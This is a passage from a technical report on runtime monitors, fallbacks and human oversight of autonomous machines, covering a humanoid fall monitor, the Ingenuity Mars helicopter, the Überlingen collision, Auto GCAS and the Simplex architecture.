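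Sun and colleagues also tested the monitor on five new runs recorded with a real G1. It recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The states came from the real robot, but a simulation determined whether each stop would have succeeded. An augmented-reality headset showed the surroundings as virtual objects, so the robot could not hit anything solid. The monitor did not trigger any stops because it was not yet connected to the robot's controls, a step Sun and colleagues leave to future work. The test therefore shows that the monitor can process real movements, but not that it can prevent a real fall.

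### Why a learned probability is not a guarantee

SIL 2 limits the rate of dangerous failures, so checking whether a monitor meets it requires knowing how many dangerous situations occur per hour as well as the share it recognises. Sun and colleagues argue from the share alone, saying that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. If the robot entered an unstoppable state once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.62% of them would miss about 6,200 in a million hours, while SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in that time.

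The percentage also applies only to states like those in the test, so it does not cover a new task, an unfamiliar push or a simulator error that affects every label in the same way. A safety rating would also have to account for faults in the computer that runs the monitor. In the fail-passive paper, Ding and colleagues say that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself support certification.

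Even before anyone certifies the monitor, engineers could use it to find which movements leave the robot unable to stop, then change the task or improve the fallback controller. For example, moving the conveyor cart a little further from the robot's arms might remove many of the unsafe states.

### Keeping the robot stopped

Once the robot is standing still, a human can take over the decisions. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, describe a latched stop on a G1 that hands instruments to a surgeon in a simulated operating room. A program on the robot watches for abnormal forces, excessive joint speeds and persistent shaking. Its rule is

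stopped = fault now, or (stopped before and no recovery signal)

The recovery signal has to come from outside, and it has no effect while the fault is still present.

The force check triggered a response in 20 ms on average. A separate check, in which an AI model interpreted camera images, took 4.8 s. Jia and colleagues caution that the two times are not directly comparable because they start from different kinds of event. But 4.8 s is several times longer than the fast remote intervention, so an automatic system may still be too slow to protect people. In situations that the cameras could not see, the robot responded correctly in all five trials with the force and motion checks on, and in 40% of trials without them.

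A remote supervisor could send the recovery signal, as long as the robot remains stable in the meantime. The supervisor would need to know whether anyone is close by, whether the robot is standing securely, and what it is holding. Ding and colleagues note that a stop during handling can leave the workpiece in an unknown position. If the robot has fallen, someone on site will probably have to inspect it and help it up.

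### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

No published international standard yet covers how a balancing robot should stop in a factory. ISO is working on one, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, a stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text, so manufacturers cannot yet certify a robot to it.

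Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, described the project at a conference in Seoul. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO approved it in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

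The draft avoids the word "humanoid" because, as Franklin explained, the industry cannot agree on what it means. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover its use in a particular workplace. The published scope does not specify the stop categories or failure rates that such robots will have to meet, so it leaves open how the standard will close the fail-passive gap.

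The standard will apply only to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, including remotely. It would therefore exclude a humanoid that a distant person steers at every step, even though that robot balances itself and would fall as hard as an autonomous one if its power failed. It would apparently cover a humanoid that walks on its own and only occasionally needs help from a remote supervisor.

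## The Mars helicopter Ingenuity: approved on Earth, flown on board

Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg helicopter that NASA's Perseverance rover carried to Mars, had to correct its balance constantly, as a walking humanoid does. Its supervisors on Earth decided whether, when and where it flew, and its onboard computers controlled it in flight. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter for NASA, planned up to five test flights in 30 days. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years, and the last one destroyed its rotor blades.

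### Why nobody on Earth could fly it

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter* gives the one-way signal time during the early flights as 15 minutes and 27 seconds. The first flight lasted 39.1 seconds, according to AOPA's *Pilots Håvard Fjær Grip*. A pilot on Earth could not have seen the takeoff until almost 15 minutes after the landing, and any correction would have needed another 15 minutes to reach Mars. By comparison, the operators of the ROTEX arm in orbit worked with a round-trip delay of five to seven seconds.

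The aircraft was also hard to fly. Grip, Lam and colleagues explain in *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter* that the air on Mars has 1–2% of the density of Earth's, which reduces the lift from a rotor of a given size about a hundredfold. Mars's weaker gravity, 38% of Earth's, makes up for part of this. Ingenuity therefore had two rotors that were very large for its weight, each 1.21 m across, which turned in opposite directions at up to 2,800 revolutions a minute. Like almost all helicopters, it was unstable without constant control, and its small size made its movements fast.

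The control loop for tilt had a crossover frequency of 2.5 to 3.0 Hz, which is roughly the fastest tilting it could counteract. A delay of τ seconds makes each correction lag behind a motion of frequency *f* by

lag = 360° × f × τ

At 3 Hz, a 10 ms delay adds a lag of 10.8°. If the design can tolerate 45° of extra lag before the corrections start to amplify the swings, the longest tolerable extra delay is 45 / (360 × 3) = 0.042 s. The signal from Earth took about 22,000 times as long. Even a simple button press takes more than five times as long, so an unaided pilot standing beside Ingenuity would probably have lost control of it too.

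### The control system on board

The rates in the table come from Grip and colleagues.

| Part of the system | Updates per second | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopes, which measure rotation | 3,200 | 0.3 ms |
| Accelerometers | 1,600 | 0.6 ms |
| Motion estimate and control commands | 500 | 2 ms |
| Laser rangefinder, which measures height | 50 | 20 ms |
| Downward-looking camera | 30 | 33 ms |

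Two kinds of computer shared the work. The navigation computer used a mobile-phone processor to combine the sensor readings into an estimate of position, speed and tilt. It was powerful, but its ordinary Linux system could not guarantee timely results. A simpler, more dependable flight computer controlled the rotors.

Each estimate reached the flight computer at least several milliseconds late. The flight computer updated it by adding the motion that the gyroscopes and accelerometers had measured in the meantime, which kept the slower computer's delays out of the control loop.

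If the flight computer missed 50 estimates in a row, a gap of 0.1 s, it switched to a simpler estimate from the motion sensors and rangefinder and began an emergency landing. A spare flight computer received the same data throughout the flight. If the first one failed, the spare could take over and would then land the helicopter.

If something went wrong in flight, the helicopter's only fallback was to land. Grip and colleagues point out that it had no true safe mode in the air, because it was unstable and its battery soon ran down. An emergency landing was also risky, since the ground below might be rougher than the planned site, so only serious faults triggered one.

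### One flight from plan to telemetry

Before Ingenuity left Earth, engineers simulated complete flights. In one set of 247, they randomly varied the wind, air density, terrain, sensor errors and computer delays. Every simulated touchdown stayed within the design limits, which included a horizontal speed of 0.5 m/s and a tilt of 15°. Grip and colleagues note that the wind data contained few rapid gusts, so the simulations tended to understate tilting.

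For each flight, people on Earth chose a series of waypoints and set the helicopter's heading and waiting time at each. They checked the takeoff and landing area for obstacles and slopes, monitored the weather, and commanded flights only for times when they expected mild conditions.

The team on Earth sent the commands for the first flight on 18 April 2021. JPL's *NASA Mars Helicopter to Make First Flight Attempt Sunday* (2021) gives the planned takeoff time as about 3:30 a.m. US Eastern time on 19 April. Perseverance relayed the commands to the helicopter. From then on, the on-board software followed a fixed sequence. It measured the helicopter's tilt on the ground, prepared its motion estimate, brought the rotors up to speed and waited until navigation was ready.

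The rotors then produced about 20% more lift than the helicopter's weight. Full control began at a height of 5 cm, or after 0.4 s at the latest. The software did not use the camera or rangefinder below about 1 m, where dust could distort their readings. Ingenuity climbed to about 3 m, hovered, turned and came down. In the last half metre, the software monitored the descent. When the descent stopped suddenly, which meant that the legs had touched the ground, the software cut the lift.

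The team expected the result at about 6:15 a.m., nearly three hours after the planned takeoff. Grip recalls in *The First Martian Pilot Tells What It's Like to Fly* that he could only wait and hope the code would work. The helicopter sent its telemetry (the record of its measurements and actions) to the rover, which relayed it to Earth for engineers to study before planning another flight.

| Stage | What people on Earth could change |
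|---|---|
| Before sending the commands | The route, height, speed, time of flight and software, and whether to fly at all |
| Between sending the commands and takeoff | At most, whatever a new command could change if it left Earth at least 15 minutes before takeoff |
| In flight | Nothing |
| After landing | The software and all plans for the next flight, but not the hardware or the landing place |

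### The rotor test of April 2021

A fault during a ground test delayed Ingenuity's first flight. On 9 April, the helicopter was due to spin its rotors at high speed without taking off, but the test ended early when a watchdog timer expired while the flight computer was switching from pre-flight to flight mode. The timer monitors the command sequence and halts it if something goes wrong. NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021) reports that the helicopter was unharmed and sent back its full telemetry.

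Over the following weekend, the engineers considered several fixes. NASA's *Work Progresses Toward Ingenuity’s First Flight on Mars* (2021) says the most robust was a small change to the flight-control software. It would change how the two flight controllers started up, but the engineers would have to reinstall software that had been stable for nearly two years.

Later that week, engineers had an alternative that used a few added commands from Earth to slightly shift the timing of the change to flight mode. NASA reports that they tested this method extensively on Earth and Mars without endangering the helicopter. Transferring and loading the new software would take several more days. The engineers scheduled a meeting to compare the analyses and test results for both remedies. NASA expected the added commands to work, and Ingenuity flew on 19 April, ten days after the failed test.

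During those ten days, the helicopter stood on the ground, where its solar panel could recharge its battery, so waiting did not make the fault more dangerous. The engineers had time to reconsider their first choice and try the alternative on the helicopter itself. In flight, the battery would have run out within minutes.

### Flight 6: wrong times on the pictures

The next serious fault occurred in flight, on 22 May 2021. Ingenuity was supposed to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m southwest at 4 m/s, take pictures along a 15 m leg to the south, then fly 50 m northeast and land. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* gives the planned flight time as 140 s. About 54 s into the flight, a fault in the stream of navigation pictures dropped one picture. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, an account by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains that every later picture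 then carried the wrong timestamp, which was the greater problem.

The navigation software used each picture's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples should appear. It treated any difference between the prediction and the picture as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's motion. When the timestamps were wrong, it kept correcting errors that did not exist.

Suppose the timestamps are wrong by one picture interval, or 33 ms. If the helicopter is tilting at 20° per second, its tilt changes by about 0.7° in that time. From a height of 10 m, this shifts the expected view by about 12 cm, as if the helicopter had drifted sideways. The controller tilts the helicopter to counter the apparent drift, but that movement creates another false error, and repeated corrections could make the helicopter swing.

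Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, at times tilting by more than 20°, and its power consumption spiked. It still landed safely within about 5 m of the intended place. Grip credits the stability margin, which is how much error the control system can absorb before the swings grow out of control. The engineers had allowed for timing errors in this margin. The rotors, actuators and battery also coped with the extra demand.

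Ignoring the camera near the ground also helped. Engineers had chosen to do this to keep dust and sudden changes in the estimate from disturbing the landing, without this fault in mind. Once the software stopped using the mistimed pictures, the helicopter stopped swinging and levelled out before touchdown.

The emergency landing for missing estimates would not have helped much here, because estimates kept arriving but were wrong. A runtime monitor that checks only whether data arrive, like the shuttle's 300 ms timer, can miss data with the wrong content.

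Grip wrote that the team now had to address the timing weakness. The team could do this while the helicopter was on the ground, using telemetry already received. Ingenuity flew another 66 times afterward.

### Flight 72: no detail on the ground

By January 2024, Ingenuity had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few distinct features. SpaceNews reports that the helicopter began having trouble navigating on Flight 70, though no more than on some earlier flights. On Flight 71, the trouble triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter hit the ground at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but appeared undamaged.

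Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and find out where it was. According to JPL's timeline, Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, took pictures and began to descend after 19 s. At around 20 s, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 s, the helicopter was back on the ground and communication had stopped. The team regained contact the next day, and pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

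The rangefinder could still measure height, but Ingenuity relied on the camera for an accurate estimate of horizontal speed. Without usable pictures, the software calculated speed by adding up measured accelerations, so errors accumulated. If the helicopter leans by 1° while the software treats it as level, it accelerates sideways at about 0.065 m/s² in Mars's gravity. Over the last second of a normal landing, when the software is designed to ignore the camera, this adds less than 0.1 m/s of sideways speed. Over the 12 s between the loss of features and the end of Flight 72, it would add almost 0.8 m/s, above the 0.5 m/s limit.

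Investigators think Ingenuity hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways and tipped sharply. The sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. Vibration then tore off the rest of one blade, and the resulting demand for power cut off communication.

This is the most likely explanation, but the data were limited. As SpaceNews reports, Grip said at a briefing that fatigue over time or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have made the blades break just before landing. The investigators rejected project officials' initial suspicion that the blades had struck the ground.

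The people who approved Flight 72 knew that Flight 71 had ended in a hard landing. They chose a much simpler flight, which avoided the risks of a long journey, but the helicopter still had to fly over featureless sand. They had few alternatives because Ingenuity could leave the sand only by flying, and more time to decide would not have given it more ground detail to navigate by.

The on-board fallback, landing, had the same weakness. Landing is a sensible response to many faults, but doing it safely requires a good estimate of horizontal speed, which navigation could not provide over bare sand. The emergency landing on Flight 71 had already shown how fast the helicopter could hit the ground in that situation.

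### What approval in advance can cover

A person approves a flight plan assuming that certain conditions will hold. Engineers designed Ingenuity for winds of up to 9 m/s, a landing slope of up to 10° and fairly flat ground with plenty of visible detail. The first five flights comfortably met the navigation system's requirements. The helicopter and its software had performed well for almost three years, but the sand ripples did not meet those requirements.

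Simulation has a similar limit. If 247 random trials all succeed, the failure rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to conditions drawn from the same range as the trials, so another thousand successes over well-textured ground would reveal very little about flight over bare sand.

**Approval in advance covers only the conditions that planners foresee.** Nobody had predicted the fault on Flight 6, and Ingenuity survived it because a general allowance for timing errors happened to be large enough. Such margins help with unforeseen faults up to a certain size. If planners can name a condition that the flight depends on, such as having enough visible features, the robot can check during the mission whether it still holds. It must check early enough to respond safely, which on Flight 72 would probably have meant before takeoff or very soon after.

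The investigation recommended navigation that works over featureless ground, which would let people safely approve flights in a wider range of conditions. It also recommended more robust handling of telemetry when something goes wrong, which would give people better evidence after a failure.

### Dividing authority on newer space robots

Newer space robots may choose more of their own actions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of foundation models, which are broadly trained AI models that developers can reuse for many tasks. In the architecture it describes, human operators propose and approve tasks, a local program monitors their execution, and fast physical feedback stays on the robot. Designers also have to specify who can approve or cancel a task and what the robot may do if human help does not arrive by the deadline.

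Several projects divide the work this way. In the SUPVIS Justin experiments, astronauts on the International Space Station chose tasks and settings for a robot on Earth, which planned and carried out its own movements. For the Perseverance rover, the AI model Claude helped with planning on Earth. The plan was checked on a digital copy of the rover before upload, and the rover carried it out on Mars.

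A plan can pass such a check and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues discuss OrbitTAMP, a program that turns written instructions into spacecraft manoeuvres. In a test with 100 instructions, an AI model interpreted 75% exactly. Automatic checking and two rounds of revision raised this to 88%, and further rounds brought no improvement. The remaining misinterpretations could be valid in form but differ from what the operator meant. A person approving a plan therefore needs to check that it fits the mission's purpose and that the spacecraft can carry it out.

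Robots can also ask for help when they are unsure. The KnowNo method produces a set of plausible next steps and asks a person to choose if there is more than one. Its statistical guarantee covers only the choice between steps, in situations like those used to calibrate it. Problems outside that guarantee, such as a slipping gripper or an inaccurate speed estimate, may require a new measurement or an immediate reaction from the robot's local controller.

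An AI model running on the robot may still be too slow for such reactions. Wang and colleagues describe a model for a ground robot that paused for 0.95 s to calculate, then carried out two seconds of movements before using a new observation. By the end of those movements, the robot was acting on information nearly 3 s old. A model like this can choose tasks or movements, but a faster controller still has to handle balance and contact.

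Wang and colleagues suggest that when a robot is about to capture a satellite, the local monitor should slow the approach or obtain another observation while a safe recovery is still possible. The robot's distance from the satellite must allow for much the same errors and movements as a factory arm's separation distance. Once the robot has gripped the satellite, the monitor must track grip strength, load and the combined motion of the two bodies.

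## Aircraft collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

An air traffic controller supervises many fast vehicles from a distance, watching them on radar and instructing their pilots by radio. Unlike Ingenuity's team, a controller can intervene during a flight, but each intervention takes several seconds. Large aircraft therefore carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without the controller. On 1 July 2002, a controller and TCAS gave an airliner's crew opposite commands near Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner, a Tupolev TU154M, collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft, killing all 71 people on board both.

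*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radio recordings, radar data and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

### How TCAS divides the work

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to work out their distance, direction and altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 ft, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 s before a predicted conflict, alerting the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 s, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

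TCAS is only partly a local controller because the pilots have to carry out its commands. The design gives them 5 s to react, after which they should climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute. In the remaining 30 s, one aircraft climbs about 750 ft and the other descends about 750 ft, so they pass roughly 1,500 ft apart.

### The controller's situation

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace that night. His colleague had gone to rest when traffic thinned out, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians were also modifying the computer systems, and this work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen and disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres.

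The controller was handling the Tupolev and the Boeing on one radio frequency and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen on another, which he had to work from a second desk. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, but the backup telephone system was faulty. Only three aircraft were involved, so a limit on aircraft per controller would not have prevented this overload.

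Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own radar and tried 11 times to telephone Zurich. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because their rules required them to coordinate first with the controller they could not reach.

### The last two minutes

Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 ft on crossing paths. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Before collision | Event |
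|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 s | A conflict alarm goes off in Karlsruhe |
| 21:33:49 | 103 s | Last chance for a normal descent instruction to preserve the required separation |
| 21:34:42 | 50 s | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 s | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 s | He finishes speaking and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
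| 21:34:58 | 34 s | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 33 s | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" command. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:00 | 32 s | An audible conflict alarm sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
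| 21:35:10 | 22 s | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | 8 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, as their training required. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend when TCAS commanded a climb, and the controller's second instruction seemed to confirm their choice. He also told them the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator, and according to their airline, none of its pilots had ever received a real advisory.

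Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 ft when they collided. If either crew had stayed level, the other aircraft would have passed well below. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but it could still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not also descended.

The controller saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed every 12 s, and in that time the aircraft came about 4.4 km closer together. The first picture to show the Boeing's descent appeared 8 s before the collision. His first instruction had taken nearly 8 s to speak, so even if he had been watching, he would have had almost no chance of resolving the conflict by then.

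### No clear rule of precedence

The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. But it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. If TCAS and the ground-proximity warning conflicted, the manual gave priority to the ground warning. It had no equally clear rule for a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

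International rules were also inconsistent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory, but put the warning in an attachment to a technical volume. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow it when the two conflicted. *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, from FlightGlobal, reports that this ambiguity led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the required procedures differently.

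ICAO told controllers not to redirect an aircraft after its pilot had reported a resolution advisory. That rule depended on the pilot's radio report reaching the controller during the busiest seconds of the flight. TCAS could have sent this information to the controller automatically, but nobody had activated that function.

BFU argues that TCAS must take priority over the controller because a resolution advisory appears only when other safeguards have failed, and consulting the controller could use up the remaining time. TCAS also updates its calculation every second and coordinates its advisories to both aircraft. A controller may know about traffic that TCAS cannot detect, such as an aircraft without a working transponder, but the pilot has no time to find out whether that is the reason for the controller's instruction.

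A rule that gave the controller priority would also have prevented this collision if both crews had followed it. But it would be a worse general rule, because a controller's own mistake may have caused the conflict.

### What changed afterwards

In 2003, ICAO revised its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

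At the time of the accident, TCAS could reverse its commands during an encounter, telling the descending aircraft to climb and the climbing one to descend. One condition for a reversal was that the aircraft had swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 ft apart. The Tupolev and the Boeing never met this condition because they descended so closely together. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and a later simulation showed that it would have triggered a reversal. This would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. TCAS version 7.1, which the EU required on large civil aircraft from December 2015, contains revised reversal logic.

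TCAS still has gaps, especially near the ground. According to the Tupolev's manual, TCAS gives no climb or descend commands below 900 ft during a descent. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*, a trade article, describes an MIT simulation of a mid-air collision in Washington, DC. Only ACAS-Xr, a newer system for helicopters, consistently avoided the collision.

### Automatic ground avoidance on fighter aircraft

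A warning system cannot help a pilot who is unable to respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 s. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" three times. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

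Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started its recovery manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g. The system compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, adds a safety buffer and takes control if the two meet. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

A simplified calculation shows how much height the manoeuvre needs. For an aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle γ, pulling up at *n* times the force of gravity with its wings already level,

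height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

An aircraft in a 45° dive at 250 m/s loses about 450 m of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. If it first spends 1 s rolling its wings level, it loses another 177 m, so recovery must begin at least 630 m above the ground.

The designers wanted the system to wait longer than an alert pilot would before pulling up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. The researchers measured how much time was then left to start a recovery that would just clear the ground. They concluded that automatic recoveries starting with less than 1.5 s left would not be a nuisance.

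In the example, the aircraft loses 265 m in 1.5 s, so the system should take over between about 890 and 630 m above the ground. The slower remote intervention in the earlier worked example takes 1.33 s, so a remote supervisor would have to react almost as soon as this 1.5 s window opened, and would miss it if they were attending to a video stream or another aircraft.

Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority:

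1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot or leave the aircraft uncontrollable. The system must not act if equipment it depends on has failed, or during aerial refuelling.
2. **Do not interfere.** The system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must begin a recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain and its buffer.

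It makes sense to put preventing collisions last, because the system is on board during every flight but prevents a crash on very few of them. If it endangered aircraft or disrupted missions on ordinary flights, pilots would have good reason to turn it off.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reports that the 2016 rescue was the fourth confirmed save. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, which would mean preventing about 74% of all F-16 deaths. AFRL helped to develop the system, so its figures aren't independent, and the count of saves doesn't show how often the system acted unnecessarily.

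### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, a general design from the 1990s. This architecture has the same three parts as the stopping system proposed for the humanoid: a normal controller, a runtime monitor and a fallback controller. In an F-16, the pilot is the normal controller and the roll and pull-up are the fallback. TCAS has a monitor but relies on the pilots to perform the fallback, and one of the crews at Überlingen did not perform it.

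The fallback can be simpler than the normal controller, so it is easier to verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its complex main controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers can replace or retrain the normal controller without having to prove it safe again.

The monitor needs to distinguish between states that are acceptable now and states from which the fallback can still prevent an accident. A car half a metre from a wall at high speed has not crashed, but no braking can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the second group the recoverable states. If *R* is the set of recoverable states, the switching condition is

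use the fallback if the normal controller's next command would take the machine outside R

Suppose a mobile robot is heading for a wall at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its monitor checks every 0.1 s, and the normal controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the next check, the robot would be 0.31 m closer and moving at 3.2 m/s, and would need another 2.56 m to stop. The monitor must therefore reject the command if the wall is less than 2.87 m away.

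The safety proof follows from the definition of *R*. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, the monitor accepts only commands that keep it in one. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over, and by definition it also keeps the machine recoverable. The proof holds however bad the normal controller is, but it assumes that the sensors and the model of the machine are accurate. Ingenuity's sensors were not accurate enough during its emergency landing, because the helicopter could not measure its horizontal speed well over bare sand.

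Engineers can calculate *R* in advance for a simple machine, but this becomes impractical for a complicated one. Auto GCAS instead simulates the recovery during flight. This accounts for the current terrain, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. A learned monitor, like the one for the humanoid, estimates the chance of recovery but does not prove that recovery is possible.

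The fallback doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which a program checks each proposed escape plan during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can still follow the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

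The design also needs a rule for when the fallback returns control. The fallback can stay in charge until someone resets it manually, as the protective stop in the factory cell does. Auto GCAS keeps control only until the aircraft is clear of the ground, because a flying aircraft cannot stop and wait for a supervisor's permission.

Precedence becomes a problem again if a machine has several fallbacks, because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft could lead into the ground. One solution is to rank the dangers and deal with the most critical first, though this may allow a less serious violation, such as leaving the permitted airspace. Another is a combined system that looks for a manoeuvre to avoid both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this costs more and takes longer to develop.

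### False alarms and missed hazards

Taking over earlier leaves more room for errors in the map, sensors or prediction, but it also produces more false alarms. Because real emergencies are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber them even at a low rate. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year, and twice in that year one of its aircraft heads for the ground. One false alarm per 1,000 hours would cause 200 unnecessary takeovers, about 99% of the total.

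Each unnecessary takeover also makes pilots less willing to leave the system on. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. If a cautious setting catches 99% of hazards but leads pilots to switch the system off for 10% of their flying, it protects against only about 89% of them. A less cautious setting that catches 95% would save more lives if pilots left the system on all the time.

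The right balance depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which can often reopen unnecessarily without doing much harm. Auto GCAS gives pilots a normal setting and one with smaller buffers for deliberate low flying. The low-flying setting interferes less but offers less protection.

When pilots have time to respond, a warning may be enough. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall in airline accidents of this kind over two decades. The warnings leave pilots in control, so a false alarm does not move the aircraft. The F-16 student also received warnings, including a command to pull up, but could not act on them.

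### Does automatic takeover remove human authority?

Auto GCAS can override pilots, but they can switch it off, choose its setting and interrupt a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could switch it off and because they knew it was 98% reliable. Pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training. This is good evidence that pilots can accept automatic takeover, though it comes from a system designed to act only after an alert pilot would have acted.

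Pilots may also choose to let an automatic system continue. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and its Garmin Autoland system took over. AIN (2026) reports that the pilots were conscious but, citing their emergency authority, left the system engaged until it landed the aircraft in Colorado.

But automatic commands can be wrong. At Überlingen, TCAS issued a command for the Boeing to descend faster when the Tupolev was already slightly below it. The command made sense only if the Tupolev climbed, and following it brought the aircraft closer together vertically.

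An automatic system that moves the controls can do more damage. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In each case, one faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high. The pilots could counter each push, but the software acted again a few seconds later. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash. MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling, not to prevent a collision, but the same fault could affect an automatic takeover. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, is limited in how often it can act, and can always be overpowered by the pilots.

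Auto GCAS has similar protections. It checks its supporting equipment and must not act if that equipment has failed. Otherwise, a false reading of which way is up could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt the recovery, but only if they are conscious and react quickly enough. Close to the ground, there may be no time to correct a wrong manoeuvre, so the equipment checks have to prevent it from starting.

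## Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi is a taxi without a driver. Its software does the driving, including emergency braking, and a person assists remotely for a few seconds when the software cannot work out how to proceed. This reverses the roles in an F-16, where the pilot flies the aircraft and Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds when the ground is too close.

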